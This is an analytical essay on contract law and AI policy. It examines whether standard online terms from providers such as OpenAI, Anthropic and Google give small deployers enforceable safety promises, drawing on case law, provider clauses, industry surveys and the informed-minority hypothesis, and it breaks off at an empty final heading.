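# Can Clickwrap Contracts Between AI Model Providers and Small Deployers Carry Real Safety Obligations?

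## Model providers, small deployers and the contracts between them

A model provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that develops a general-purpose AI model and sells access to it. Small businesses that build on these models usually do so under a clickwrap contract, a standard contract that the buyer accepts online by clicking a button or ticking a box, with no chance to change the wording. Some arguments about AI policy depend on customers using these contracts to obtain safety obligations from providers, meaning duties about how a provider tests, documents, monitors or changes its model to prevent harm. Whether a clickwrap contract can carry such a duty depends partly on contract law and partly on what small firms can get providers to promise.

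### From the provider to the shopper

A small deployer might be a ten-person firm that builds a customer-service chatbot for online shops. The chatbot answers shoppers' questions about deliveries and refunds. The firm has no model of its own, so when a shopper types a question, its software adds instructions and the shop's refund policy and sends the text to a provider through an API (application programming interface, a channel through which one program calls another). The model runs on the provider's machines and returns an answer. The firm pays the provider about $300 a month, or $3,600 a year.

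In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". The terms are relative, so the ten-person firm is downstream of the provider and upstream of the shops. Starting from 36 model providers, they used more than 13,000 public documents, such as news stories, press releases and company blogs, to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The map probably still misses most firms like the one in the example, because firms rarely announce that they have opened a $300 account.

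Safety work is divided along the same chain. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, who studies the economics of AI regulation, gives the example of a company whose software summarises doctors' notes. The model's developer decides on training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation, while the software company handles clinical validation, human review and error monitoring. The developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find weaknesses inherited from the model. The chatbot firm is in the same position. It can check whether the chatbot quotes a refund policy correctly, but it depends on the provider to learn which tests were run before release or what changed in last week's update, and the contract is the only formal tie between them.

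The word "provider" has a second meaning in European law. Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name is the system's provider, even if the system runs on someone else's model. The chatbot firm may therefore be a provider under the Act. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the Act also treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider. In what follows, "provider" means the model's developer, and the chatbot firm is a "small deployer", a business that uses a provider's model in its work or product and accepts the standard terms without negotiating.

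### How a click makes a contract

Individuals and small businesses get off-the-shelf terms, according to an account for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, by Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene, partners at the law firm Goodwin. They say larger companies can buy an enterprise version, and only the largest, with specific needs, can negotiate. Contracts with better protection generally cost more.

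Customers at the bottom tier can form a contract in seconds. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* take effect when the customer first consents electronically or first uses the service, whichever is earlier. The customer may then build the model into products for its own clients. Under OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, customers could enter the contract by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form, or using the services.

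American courts apply ordinary contract rules to these contracts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, restated them in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). The customer must have actual notice of the terms or be in a position where a reasonable person would have noticed them. Both sides must also show that they agree. A customer can do this by conduct if she knows, or should know, that the other side will take it as agreement.

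How well a website meets those two conditions depends on its design. Under a "browsewrap", the site's operator treats visitors as having agreed merely because they browsed, and courts consistently refuse to enforce that. A "sign-in wrap" puts a link to the terms near a button that does something else, such as creating an account, and court rulings on these vary. A clickwrap shows users the terms and asks them to click or tick a box to accept, and courts "routinely enforce" it.

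Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to gym classes through a sign-in wrap. She passed three screens that mentioned the terms, pressing "Continue" and finally "Redeem now", and the company later tried to hold her to an arbitration clause. Two of the three judges ruled that the clause did not bind her. They found that the notice on one screen was too faint and too far from the button, and that nothing on the others told her that pressing the button meant agreeing. The dissenting judge complained that the ruling would drive websites to the only safe harbours left, clickwrap and the stricter "scrollwrap", which makes the user scroll through the whole text first. In *The Ninth Circuit Has a Lot to Say About Online Contract Formation*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2025) doubted that this was new, writing that courts had been pushing websites that way for years.

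Courts remain unpredictable about the weaker designs. A year after the Ninth Circuit rejected ClassPass's terms, another court enforced them on similar sign-up pages from around the same period. *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation?* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the different outcomes to tiny differences between the pages. Silence is even less likely to count as acceptance. In August 2026 the law firm Ballard Spahr reported a Ninth Circuit ruling that an employee had not accepted an arbitration agreement by failing to respond to four emails about it, none of which the employer could show he had opened.

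A recorded click avoids most of this trouble, and courts enforce it even when the result seems harsh. The law firm Proskauer describes a February 2026 case, *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot*, in which a fraud victim had sent money through a Bitcoin machine. A federal court in Indiana sent his claim to arbitration because he had accepted the operator's terms on the machine's screen.

Business customers get no gentler treatment. The Southern District of New York's *Diedrich v. Wolters Kluwer* (2024) is the closest of these cases to the ten-person firm. Gregory Diedrich prepared tax returns for other people with a program called TaxWise, whose licence he had accepted while installing it. By his account the program failed to prompt him for forms that the US tax authority requires, and the authority fined him $287,640. He sued the vendor, without a lawyer, and argued that he had only pushed "another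 button" to get the software working. The judge replied that clickwrap agreements are enforceable and dismissed the suit on two grounds:

- The licence gave customers one year to sue, counted from the breach and not from the loss. Diedrich was years late, and ten days late even on his own reckoning.
- The vendor had disclaimed any promise that the software would satisfy regulatory obligations, and had left the customer with the entire risk of its performance.

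So the ten-person firm has a real contract, which binds the provider as well as the firm. If a provider wrote a safety promise into its online terms, the firm could rely on it as fully as on a signed one. Diedrich lost because of what he had agreed to, and what a small deployer can expect likewise depends mostly on what it and the provider have agreed.

### The claim that regulation will "propagate back"

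In the autumn of 2023, EU negotiators settling the final text of the AI Act disagreed over whether to put duties on general-purpose models or only on the products that firms build with them. Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral wanted to regulate only the products, arguing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said that lawmakers ban malware but do not regulate the programming language C just because somebody might write malware in it.

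Much of what makes a chatbot safe or unsafe happens before the chatbot firm touches the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) attributes an answer to supporters of downstream-only rules and argues against it. On this argument, if the law requires the ten-person firm to meet a safety standard it cannot meet alone, the firm will buy only from a provider that supplies enough information and guarantees to show that the finished product will be safe. Providers want customers, so they will offer those guarantees. Regulation will then "propagate back" up the chain, and lawmakers will never have to address the provider. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, did not name anyone who had made this argument, but the argument is coherent and attractive to a legislature that would like to write fewer rules.

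The institute read the terms of five developers (OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI). All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. Four capped their liability at $200 or less, or at whatever the customer had paid (four in the paper's table, but five in its text). Four demanded an indemnity, a promise by the customer to cover the developer's costs when a third party sues, where the customer had broken the terms. Two demanded one for claims over the customer's own content or data. Only Anthropic asked business customers to cover essentially any claim connected with their use of its API, even where they had done nothing wrong. The institute added that consumer law blocks some of these clauses in some countries, but is less likely to help a business that buys from another business.

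Those terms no longer apply. Anthropic, for instance, has since narrowed its indemnity considerably and now caps liability at the customer's last twelve months of fees, which is $3,600 for the example firm.

The 2023 findings also prove less than the institute wanted. Two of the five documents, Meta's and Inflection's, look like terms for those companies' own chatbots, not for businesses building on an API. A more serious problem is that the propagate-back argument predicts what buyers will demand once a law binds them, and no such law was in force in October 2023. The institute did establish that developers were not volunteering assurances. It expected this to continue because small firms "will probably lack the negotiating power" to change the terms, which is plausible, but the paper offers no evidence for it.

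*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a case in which a safety rule that applies only to the downstream firm leads the provider to do less on safety. In the paper's game, the developer of a general-purpose model moves first, and a specialist then adapts the model for one market. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The developer builds the model to a safety level β₀ at a cost of c₀β₀², and the specialist raises it to β₁ at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². The product then earns rβ₁, which the two firms share.

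An example with illustrative numbers, not taken from the paper, shows the mechanism. Suppose r is 4, both cost factors are 1, and the firms split revenue equally. With no regulation, each firm adds one unit of safety, so the product reaches 2 and each firm makes a profit of 3. Now suppose the law requires only the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of 1.9. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 1.9 whatever the developer does, so it stops spending on safety and keeps its half of the revenue, 3.8. The specialist adds all the safety and makes a profit of 0.19, which is still better than closing down. The rule therefore lowers safety from 2 to 1.9.

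Laufer and his co-authors call a rule like this "weak" because it requires no more than the market was already delivering. They also found that suitable minimum safety levels for both firms can leave everyone better off. In the same example, requiring a safety level of 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 for the finished product raises safety to 2.2 and each firm's profit to 3.19, because each firm can spend on safety knowing that the other must too.

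This does not fully refute the propagate-back argument, which relies on deployers being able to ask for safety promises and turn to rival developers. The specialist in the game can do neither, because the firms bargain only over money and there is only one developer. If a small deployer can obtain a safety promise and hold the provider to it, its demand for safety may well influence the provider; otherwise, the game is the better guide.

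### Five tests for a safety promise

Suppose a provider promised in its standard terms to test, before releasing each new version, whether outsiders can trick the model into revealing personal data, and to tell every customer within 15 days if the model fails. That promise would change what the provider does only if it met five conditions. The same conditions apply to clauses that the law requires the parties to include and to duties that the law places directly on the developer.

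1. The contract must name specific safety conduct. The imagined promise does, since a reader could say whether the provider had kept it. A statement that the provider cares about safety gives nobody anything to enforce.
2. The provider must be unable to drop the promise at will. If it can post new terms next month without the sentence, the customer has a description of current practice and little more.
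3. Someone must be able to detect a breach. The testing happens inside the provider's own systems, and a chatbot that gives sensible answers about refunds tells the ten-person firm nothing about whether the test ever took place.
4. Someone must have both the right and the motive to enforce. The firm has the right, as a party to the contract, but may not think a dispute worth the trouble over a $300 monthly bill. A shopper whose data leaked has the motive, but she never signed anything with the provider.
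5. The remedy must be large enough to matter, above all to the provider. If the most the firm can recover is a year's fees, then breaking the promise to this customer costs the provider at most $3,600, and skipping the test may well save more than that.

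## What the standard contracts require of each side

The contract that the ten-person firm accepts with a click is a bundle of documents. A main agreement covers payment, liability and disputes, and makes other documents part of the contract by naming them, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. These usually include a usage policy (the provider's list of forbidden and restricted uses), terms for particular services, and an addendum on personal data.

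Anthropic's main agreement is the Commercial Terms of Service. Firms that build on the Gemini models accept Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, in force since March 23, 2026, and a general agreement for Google's APIs, which contains the warranty and liability clauses.

OpenAI's agreement has changed since May 2025. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms and logs changes to them, records an update on December 1, 2025, which appears to have kept most of the clauses that matter here. The passages ConductAtlas quotes from the new text match the old wording on who owns outputs, which damages neither side can claim, and when a customer may leave after a cut in functionality. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies, which the US government's purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026, keeps the May 2025 wording on several other clauses. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI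 Business Terms* (2026) records that OpenAI changed five of the commercial agreement's 215 sentences on June 13, 2026. Those changes may be minor, since the change ConductAtlas logged in May removed two words from the page's header.

### What the firm owes the provider

All three providers leave customers to check outputs themselves. Under Anthropic's terms, the firm must judge whether the model's answers suit its purpose, decide where a person should review them, and warn its users not to rely on factual statements without checking. "Users" covers the firm's clients and their end users, so the warning has to reach both the shops and the shoppers who ask about refunds. OpenAI makes the customer "solely responsible" for all use of outputs and for evaluating their accuracy. In an earlier version of its terms, *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google asked customers to use discretion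 before relying on generated content and made them responsible for using it. The current version still makes the developer responsible, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*.

The firm must also ensure that it and its users follow the provider's policies, and Anthropic can ask for information to verify the customer's identity and how it uses the model. All three providers protect their business by banning customers from building competing models. Other restrictions concern safety. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", but does not promise to keep those mitigations in place. In 2024 Google asked customers to lower safety settings only where their use required it, and reserved the right to review applications with lowered settings.

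OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, also make the user responsible for what the company's agentic features do. These agents act for the user without approval at every step, and the user must set limits, give clear instructions and review their actions.

Providers can write a detailed safety duty when the customer owes it. OpenAI's addendum for agencies that use its government cloud service requires them to restrict chat applications to set topics or trusted documents, and to run moderation software. They must also tell OpenAI about notable spikes in severe abuse and have a person review generated code before it goes live. Anyone with access to an agency's systems could check whether it had done these things. OpenAI's own commitments in the addendum cover where it stores data and reasonable efforts to keep its security accreditation.

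The firm must also indemnify the provider against some third parties' claims. Anthropic requires this for claims about data that the firm or its users put in, or about uses that broke the usage rules. OpenAI's May 2025 clause is much broader, covering any claim related to the customer's application or to "Customer Content", which OpenAI defines to include the model's outputs. If the chatbot falsely accused a named shopper of fraud and she sued OpenAI, the clause, read literally, would make the ten-person firm pay, although OpenAI's model wrote the accusation. OpenAI deletes this indemnity for federal agencies, but still makes them warrant that their applications will not lead to claims against OpenAI.

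### What the provider owes the firm

Providers accept real duties about data. OpenAI will use a customer's content only to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It will not use that content to develop its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. It has also committed to following a published list of security measures. The November 2024 version requires OpenAI to encrypt data in storage and in transit, and to give only employees who support the service access to the systems that run it. A customer can ask once a year for the latest independent audit report on OpenAI's security, and can end the agreement if OpenAI materially weakens its overall security. A data processing addendum, in force since January 1, 2026, is also part of the agreement (OpenAI, 2025).

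Anthropic may not train models on its commercial customers' content unless they opt in. It must keep that content confidential and protect it with at least reasonable care, and it too has a data addendum. An exception applies to what Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* call "Covered Models", a label the company can attach to any model it chooses. For those models, the customer agrees that Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs and review them for safety, even if it had earlier promised not to retain them. Such reviews may well prevent harm, but the clause does not require Anthropic to carry them out or to tell the customer what they find.

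Google's promises about data use depend on whether the customer pays. In the 2024 version of its terms, Google said it would not use prompts and responses from the paid service to improve its products. Free users agreed that Google would use theirs for this purpose and that human reviewers might read them. According to ConductAtlas, the current terms treat product improvement the same way. A firm whose application serves people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK must use the paid service.

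Copyright is the other area where providers carry some of the risk. Anthropic will defend a paying customer, and cover any judgment, if a third party claims that authorised use of the service or its outputs infringes intellectual property rights. The promise also covers the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI indemnifies customers for claims over the services, and its service terms extend this to outputs. Both companies exclude many situations. OpenAI will not cover an output if the customer ignored relevant filtering or safety features, or if the claim concerns an output that the customer modified or combined with other companies' products. The chatbot firm routinely combines outputs with its own software and the shop's refund policy, so it cannot be sure of coverage. Still, OpenAI exempted the output indemnity from its liability cap and agreed not to reduce it materially without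 the customer's written consent, which shows that a provider can bind itself firmly in a standard contract if it chooses.

OpenAI comes closest to a duty about model changes in its clause on updates. If an update materially reduces the functionality of the services, OpenAI must email the customer, who then has five business days to give notice and leave. ConductAtlas found the same five-day window in the 2026 text. Because the clause covers only functionality, OpenAI would not obviously have to email a firm about an update that made its chatbot easier to trick into revealing a shopper's address.

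Early releases come with even fewer promises. Anthropic supplies beta services "as is" and owes no indemnity for them, and OpenAI warns that its beta services have not gone through the same security measures and auditing as its regular services. An April version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), since replaced, limited customers to evaluation and testing unless Google agreed otherwise in writing.

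The table lists each side's obligations. The OpenAI column follows the May 2025 agreement, checked against the 2026 extracts, the April 2026 government version and the November 2026 service terms. Entries marked "2024" come from Google's older text.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outputs | Customer | Customer, who must also warn its users | Customer |
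| Obeying the usage policy | Customer, who also answers for its end users | Customer, who must also help Anthropic verify its use | Customer |
| Warranties by the provider | Services will match the "Documentation"; otherwise "as is" | Authority to make the contract; otherwise "as is" | Left to the general agreement for Google's APIs |
| Data security | Provider follows listed measures and shares an audit report | Provider takes at least reasonable care and follows a data addendum | Provider follows a data addendum for paid services (2024) |
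| Privacy | No use for development without the customer's agreement | No training unless the customer opts in; may keep and review data for Covered Models | No use of paid customers' prompts to improve products |
| Indemnity by the provider | Intellectual property claims over services and outputs | Intellectual property claims over services and outputs | None in the Gemini terms (2024) |
| Indemnity by the customer | Breaches, its applications, inputs and outputs (May 2025 text) | Its inputs, and breaches of the usage rules | None in the Gemini terms (2024) |
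| Obeying the law | Customer; provider on privacy | Both sides | Customer (2024) |
| Testing the model | No express duty | No express duty | None in the Gemini terms (2024) |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic expressly agrees to test a model before release, give the customer the results, report a newly discovered weakness or keep the model's refusals up to a given standard. Google did describe the model's behaviour in one sentence of its 2024 terms, stating that the services "include safety features to block harmful content". A customer might call that a promise that such features exist, but it sets no level of performance, so a filter that caught one harmful answer in ten might satisfy it. The only statement on safety that ConductAtlas highlights in its entry on Google's 2026 terms is that Google gives no warranty that its robotics models will work safely with the customer's hardware.

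The standard contracts therefore contain no express promise to test. A duty to test might still arise from either of two more general clauses, one in OpenAI's agreement and one in Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's promise that its services match the documentation

OpenAI warrants that the services "will conform in all material respects with the Documentation", which it defines as the documentation it provides to the customer "or otherwise makes publicly available". A warranty is a promise that the product is as described, and a seller can break it without having been careless. Both the warranty and the definition appear word for word in the government agreement of April 2026, so they are probably also in the commercial agreement. OpenAI's "as is" disclaimer is expressly subject to this warranty, so it does not cancel the warranty.

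OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, reporting the tests it ran and the risks it found. The firm could argue that a system card counts as Documentation because it is public and documents the model behind the API, and that OpenAI could have limited the term to the technical manual if it had meant only that. California law governs the agreement for customers outside Europe, and it resolves ambiguities that can't otherwise be settled against the side that caused them, usually the drafter. Anthropic's agreement guards against this rule with a clause under which neither party counts as the drafter, but OpenAI's has no such clause.

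The contract text better supports the argument that "Documentation" does not include safety reports. Elsewhere, OpenAI uses the word for instructions, including the limits on how much customers may use the service. The service terms require API customers to follow "the applicable documentation" and give the address of the developer manual. The definition of "Services" lists documentation and websites as separate items, which suggests that OpenAI does not regard everything on its website as documentation. An arbitrator would probably conclude that the word covers the manual but not safety reports.

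Even if the firm won that point, the warranty would only require the service to match the Documentation, whatever level of safety the Documentation describes. Suppose a system card reported that the model refused 95 of 100 attempts to make it reveal personal data. If the model that the firm reaches through the API refused only 60, the firm would have a reasonable claim that the service does not conform. But if the card had reported 60 refusals, the same model would conform. Because the report covers one model, the warranty also would not oblige OpenAI to repeat the test on the next one.

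Statements about OpenAI's regular practice seem at first to give the deployer a stronger claim. OpenAI's security page states that it regularly evaluates its models with industry benchmarks, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and ongoing monitoring. If OpenAI stopped, the statement would become false, but the services might behave as before. The deployer would have to argue that being a tested model is itself a feature of the service, as "inspected" can be a feature of a second-hand car. That argument is possible, but it stretches a clause about conformity. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an account of its safety practices on an OECD site, gives the deployer even less support. In it, OpenAI describes past work with government institutes and outside testers such as METR and Apollo, and says that it reports their findings "where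 possible and relevant", an exception that makes the commitment hard to break.

The warranty is most useful where the developer manual describes a safety feature. If the manual describes a filter as screening for certain content and the filter does not, the firm does not need to argue about system cards. The firm must still have used the service as the agreement requires, and the feature must not be a beta. OpenAI also writes the manual, and can presumably remove the description along with the feature.

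### Anthropic's promise to obey the law

Anthropic offers no warranty about documentation, but its terms include a general promise, headed "Compliance", that each party will comply with all laws that apply to Anthropic's provision of the services and to the customer's use of them. OpenAI made no equally general promise in its May 2025 agreement, though it did commit to its data addendum.

Suppose a statute required developers to test every new model for leaks of personal data before selling access to it, and left enforcement to a regulator. A firm that bought access would have no claim under the statute itself. Under Anthropic's clause, however, Anthropic would also owe that duty to each customer, so skipping the test would breach the contract. The firm could give notice, end the agreement if Anthropic did not fix the breach within 30 days, and claim whatever damages the contract allows.

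The wording favours this reading, because Anthropic's terms refer to "all laws", mention privacy laws only as an example, and provide elsewhere that "including" does not limit what comes before it. But the law must apply to the *provision* of the services. A rule about what a developer must do before it sells access fits that condition comfortably. Rules about training runs, protecting employees who report dangers, or filing reports with a regulator fit much less well, and safety statutes tend to contain rules of all these kinds.

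European customers have a further problem because they contract with Anthropic Ireland, Limited, while customers elsewhere contract with the American company, Anthropic, PBC. The promise binds "each party" to the contract. If a duty to test falls on the American company as the model's developer, the Irish company may have broken no law, and so may have kept its promise. A customer could reply that the Irish company cannot lawfully provide an untested model, but whether that is right depends on how the statute allocates its duties.

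An arbitrator might also hesitate to accept this result, because legislatures sometimes leave enforcement to a regulator on purpose. Anthropic could say that a routine assurance of lawful conduct was never meant to give every customer a private claim. The firm can answer that it is suing on a promise that Anthropic made to it and that it paid for. The compliance clause seems a better basis for a safety claim than OpenAI's documentation warranty, because the firm can rely on the ordinary meaning of the words. But the clause requires only what the statute requires, so it doesn't require a test where no law does, and the contractual duty ends if the legislature repeals the law.

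The firm also promises in this clause to obey every law that applies to its own use of the model. Anthropic can enforce that promise quickly, because it may suspend the firm's access if it reasonably believes that the firm or one of its users has broken it, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes. A firm that suspects Anthropic of breaking the law has no equivalent way to make it comply while the dispute goes on.

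### Why published safety frameworks stay outside the contract

Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. These frameworks are the closest thing to the safety promise in the example, and a customer may have chosen a provider because of one. But the entire-agreement clause, also called a merger or integration clause, usually keeps them out of the contract.

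An entire-agreement clause lists the documents that make up the contract. Anthropic's clause makes the terms the parties' "entire understanding" about the services. It names the usage policy, the supported regions policy, the service-specific terms, the data addendum, the pricing page and anything else the terms incorporate by reference. The safety framework is not among the named documents. OpenAI includes its usage policies, its sharing and publication policy, its service-specific terms and the customer's order forms. Everything else is superseded, including "prior or contemporaneous agreements, communications and understandings". ConductAtlas' *Agreement supersedes all prior agreements* (2026) shows that this language is still in the January 2026 text.

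So a framework that the firm read before clicking has no contractual force of its own. What if the provider publishes one afterwards? Anthropic's clause is not limited to earlier statements, and its terms allow changes in only two ways: Anthropic updates the terms themselves, or both parties sign an amendment. A new framework on the company's website is neither. (The power to update the terms has its own consequences for any promise they contain.)

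Courts in the United States generally respect clauses stating that the written agreement is complete. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites *Ungerleider v. Gordon*, a federal appeals case from 2000 in which the court refused to enforce an alleged earlier promise partly because the written agreement described itself as complete. The exceptions it identifies mostly involve agreements too bare to be taken for the whole deal. In a 1993 case, for example, the agreement identified no prices, products or services. Provider terms that link to a price list and define the services are much more complete than that.

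A customer may try to get around the clause by claiming that the framework was a misrepresentation, a false statement that led it to sign, rather than a broken promise. According to Newman and Sawicki, however, American courts usually let warranty disclaimers defeat claims for careless misstatements, and increasingly even claims for deliberate ones. The clause does not bind a public authority that objects to misleading statements, since the authority never signed it, but that objection rests on the law rather than the contract.

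OpenAI's documentation warranty partly avoids this problem because it is in the agreement itself and brings in whatever counts as "Documentation." The warranty's scope therefore depends heavily on what that word means.

A provider could still give its safety framework contractual force without much difficulty. Privacy commitments became part of the contract because the providers named their data addenda in the agreement. Anthropic or OpenAI could name its framework there too, and add a sentence promising to follow it. They have not, probably because every customer could then bring a claim over it.

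### How typical these terms are

Newman and Sawicki, two American law professors, provide the broadest evidence on terms across the industry. In late 2024 they started with 101 generative AI products, drawn from the venture capital firm a16z's list of the fifty most visited web products and a list kept by a technology law firm. One product shut down, and they dropped 14 others, mostly because public terms did not govern the customer relationship or because the product was cloud infrastructure, which left 86. Their research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, including every policy the terms incorporated. At least two assistants coded each set by hand, and the professors resolved disagreements.

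They looked for three kinds of clause that can wipe out a customer's claim altogether:

| Clause | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Purports to void negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Entire-agreement (merger) clause | 58 | 67.4% |
| At least two of the three | 78 | 90.7% |
| All three | 50 | 58.1% |

The warranty clauses generally meet American commercial law's requirements for a disclaimer. They are conspicuous, use the phrase "as is" and mention "merchantability", the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A firm with no contractual promise to rely on might instead claim negligence, arguing that the provider failed to take reasonable care, for instance by releasing an update without checking it. A clause that bars negligence claims therefore removes the most obvious alternative. Newman and Sawicki found that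 some providers use the traditional formula that the user assumes the risk, while others disclaim all liability for use of the product. American courts generally uphold clauses that bar negligence claims, and more so than in the past, but Newman and Sawicki consider it unclear whether courts will enforce the most sweeping versions.

These figures describe a different market from the chatbot firm's. The a16z list ranks products by web visits, so the sample leans heavily towards consumer tools, and the professors left out the cloud AI services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, as well as four enterprise products that typically rely on private contracts. Among business terms, Anthropic's commercial agreement allows negligence claims, subject to the same cap as other claims, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Only two of the 86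 products, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, came with a promise to protect users from copyright claims over outputs, which both OpenAI and Anthropic give their API customers. The 84.9% therefore does not measure the share of API providers that exclude liability for negligence.

Disclaimers are also common in a larger, looser sample from ConductAtlas, which tracks online platforms of all kinds, from Netflix to sellers of marketing software. Its *No warranty that Services will meet Customer requirements* (2026) reports a similar disclaimer on 292 of 352 platforms, or 83%. ConductAtlas also reports entire-agreement clauses on 298 of the 352, but its method of sorting clauses is doubtful. Its examples include a Pinterest clause on transferring the contract and a Twitch clause on which terms outlast termination, and neither is an entire-agreement clause. Newman and Sawicki's lower figure of 67.4%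 is more reliable because people read each document.

Newman and Sawicki describe an earlier study by Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, which looked at the use restrictions of only a few of the best-known AI firms. It concluded that these restrictions will not work as private regulation of how people use powerful models. If that is right, even the contracts' existing safety duties, which fall on customers, may achieve little.

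These surveys did not count promises by providers to test or monitor their models. Newman and Sawicki coded for copyright terms and for 16 kinds of clause that affect disputes, and a commitment to safety testing would have fit neither group. Their study shows how thoroughly AI companies limit claims against themselves, but not whether some smaller vendor among the 86 has promised more on safety than OpenAI or Anthropic.

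## Who reads the terms, and whether a few readers protect the rest

The ten-person firm probably accepts its provider's terms without reading them. Some economists and lawyers argue that this need not hurt the firm. If enough other customers read and compare contracts, sellers must write terms that satisfy those customers, and everyone who clicks gets the same terms. Supporters of this argument, called the informed-minority hypothesis, have often used it to oppose regulation of standard contracts. It could also explain how small deployers might get safety promises without asking for them.

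### How a few readers could protect everyone

Schwartz and Wilde (1979), in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information*, gave the argument its best-known legal form. They thought lawmakers should ask whether enough people were comparing offers to keep sellers competitive, whereas lawmakers at the time tended to ask whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well. A shop cannot cheaply tell careful customers from careless ones, and writing a separate contract for each would cost too much, so it gives careless customers the same deal it offers to keep the careful ones.

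The simplest version takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose a seller earns a margin of m on each customer, and a good term, such as free repairs, would cost it k per customer. A share s of the customers is informed. These customers know whether the contract contains the term and buy elsewhere if it doesn't, while everyone else buys anyway. If the seller offers the term, it keeps all its customers and earns m − k on each. If it leaves the term out, it loses the informed ones and earns an average of (1 − s)m per original customer. Offering the term therefore pays when

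m − k ≥ (1 − s)m, which simplifies to s ≥ k/m.

If a seller earns a margin of $10 per customer and a term costs it $0.50 per customer, at least 5% of customers must be informed for the seller to offer the term. If only 0.2% are, leaving the term out costs the seller an average of $0.02 per customer, so it will offer only terms that cost that much or less.

Schwartz and Wilde's example about prices fits the same rule. A shop pays $200 for a clothes dryer. The competitive price is $400, which just covers the shop's fixed costs, and buyers will pay up to $500. A shop that charges $500 earns $300 on each dryer instead of $200 but loses every customer who also visits a competitor. If the $100 saving counts as the good term, at least 100/300, or one third, of buyers must be informed to keep the price at $400. Surveys from the period suggested that at least 35% of buyers of such appliances visited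 two or more shops, so Schwartz and Wilde expected the competitive price to hold.

Schwartz and Wilde were less confident about contract terms. Reading a clause takes more effort than reading a price tag, and some people who compare prices carefully ignore the contract. They therefore proposed a test for clauses that nearly all sellers use and that appear in fine print and legal jargon. Under their test, in a market like the one for dryers, officials should presume that such a clause exploits buyers if more than a third of comparison shoppers ignore terms.

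The rule also requires that readers be willing to leave, that a competitor offer what they want, and that they want what the non-readers would want if they had read the contract. The law professor Clayton Gillette considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because one group of buyers may have quite different preferences from another. Non-readers also lose their protection if the seller can identify the informed customers and offer them separate terms, as Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged.

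### One or two shoppers in a thousand

For decades, hardly anyone measured how many buyers were informed. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 software shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read at most a small part of it.

An earlier working paper version of the study, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), gives more detail on a slightly smaller sample of 45,091 households and 66 companies. A research firm had recruited a representative panel of American households and recorded every web page they opened in January 2007 and how long they spent on it. The researchers chose companies that let shoppers open the licence before buying but did not require it.

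Many visitors to a software company's website are not shopping, so the researchers used three definitions of a shopper. The loosest counted anyone who viewed at least two pages, and the strictest counted only people who began to pay. Under the loosest, shoppers opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software, or about 0.05%. Among those who began to pay, with each person's visits over the month combined, 6 of 3,534 opened it, or 0.17%, the highest rate for paid software under any definition.

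These figures probably overstate how many people read the terms, because the researchers counted anyone who stayed on the licence page for at least one second. In the loosest group, the median stay was 29 seconds, but the average licence had about 2,300 words, which takes an adult eight to ten minutes to read. Shoppers rarely learned about the terms elsewhere either. The researchers checked 25 popular websites that might discuss licences, such as consumer-review and technology-news sites, and found only three shopping sessions that included a relevant page.

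Bakos and colleagues used a more general version of the k/m rule to estimate the share of readers the hypothesis requires, taking a year of maintenance and support as the term. Sellers typically charged 25–30% of the software's price for it, so the researchers put its cost at about 20% of the price. Another copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so the margin is close to the full price and the required share is about 20%. The observed share was about 0.1%, or 200 times smaller. Even under an assumption that strongly favoured the hypothesis, it reached only 1.4%.

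Marotta-Wurgler told NYU Law Magazine that the hypothesis that a few readers protect the rest "doesn't appear to hold water", at least in this market. The evidence supports her, but in an earlier sample of software licences she had collected, about three quarters of the companies promised free support for some period, usually a year. Under the k/m rule, almost none of them should have. They may have feared for their reputations, or shoppers may have learned about the support from the sales page. A seller can therefore have good reasons to offer a costly term that almost nobody finds by reading the contract.

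### Whether a click makes people read

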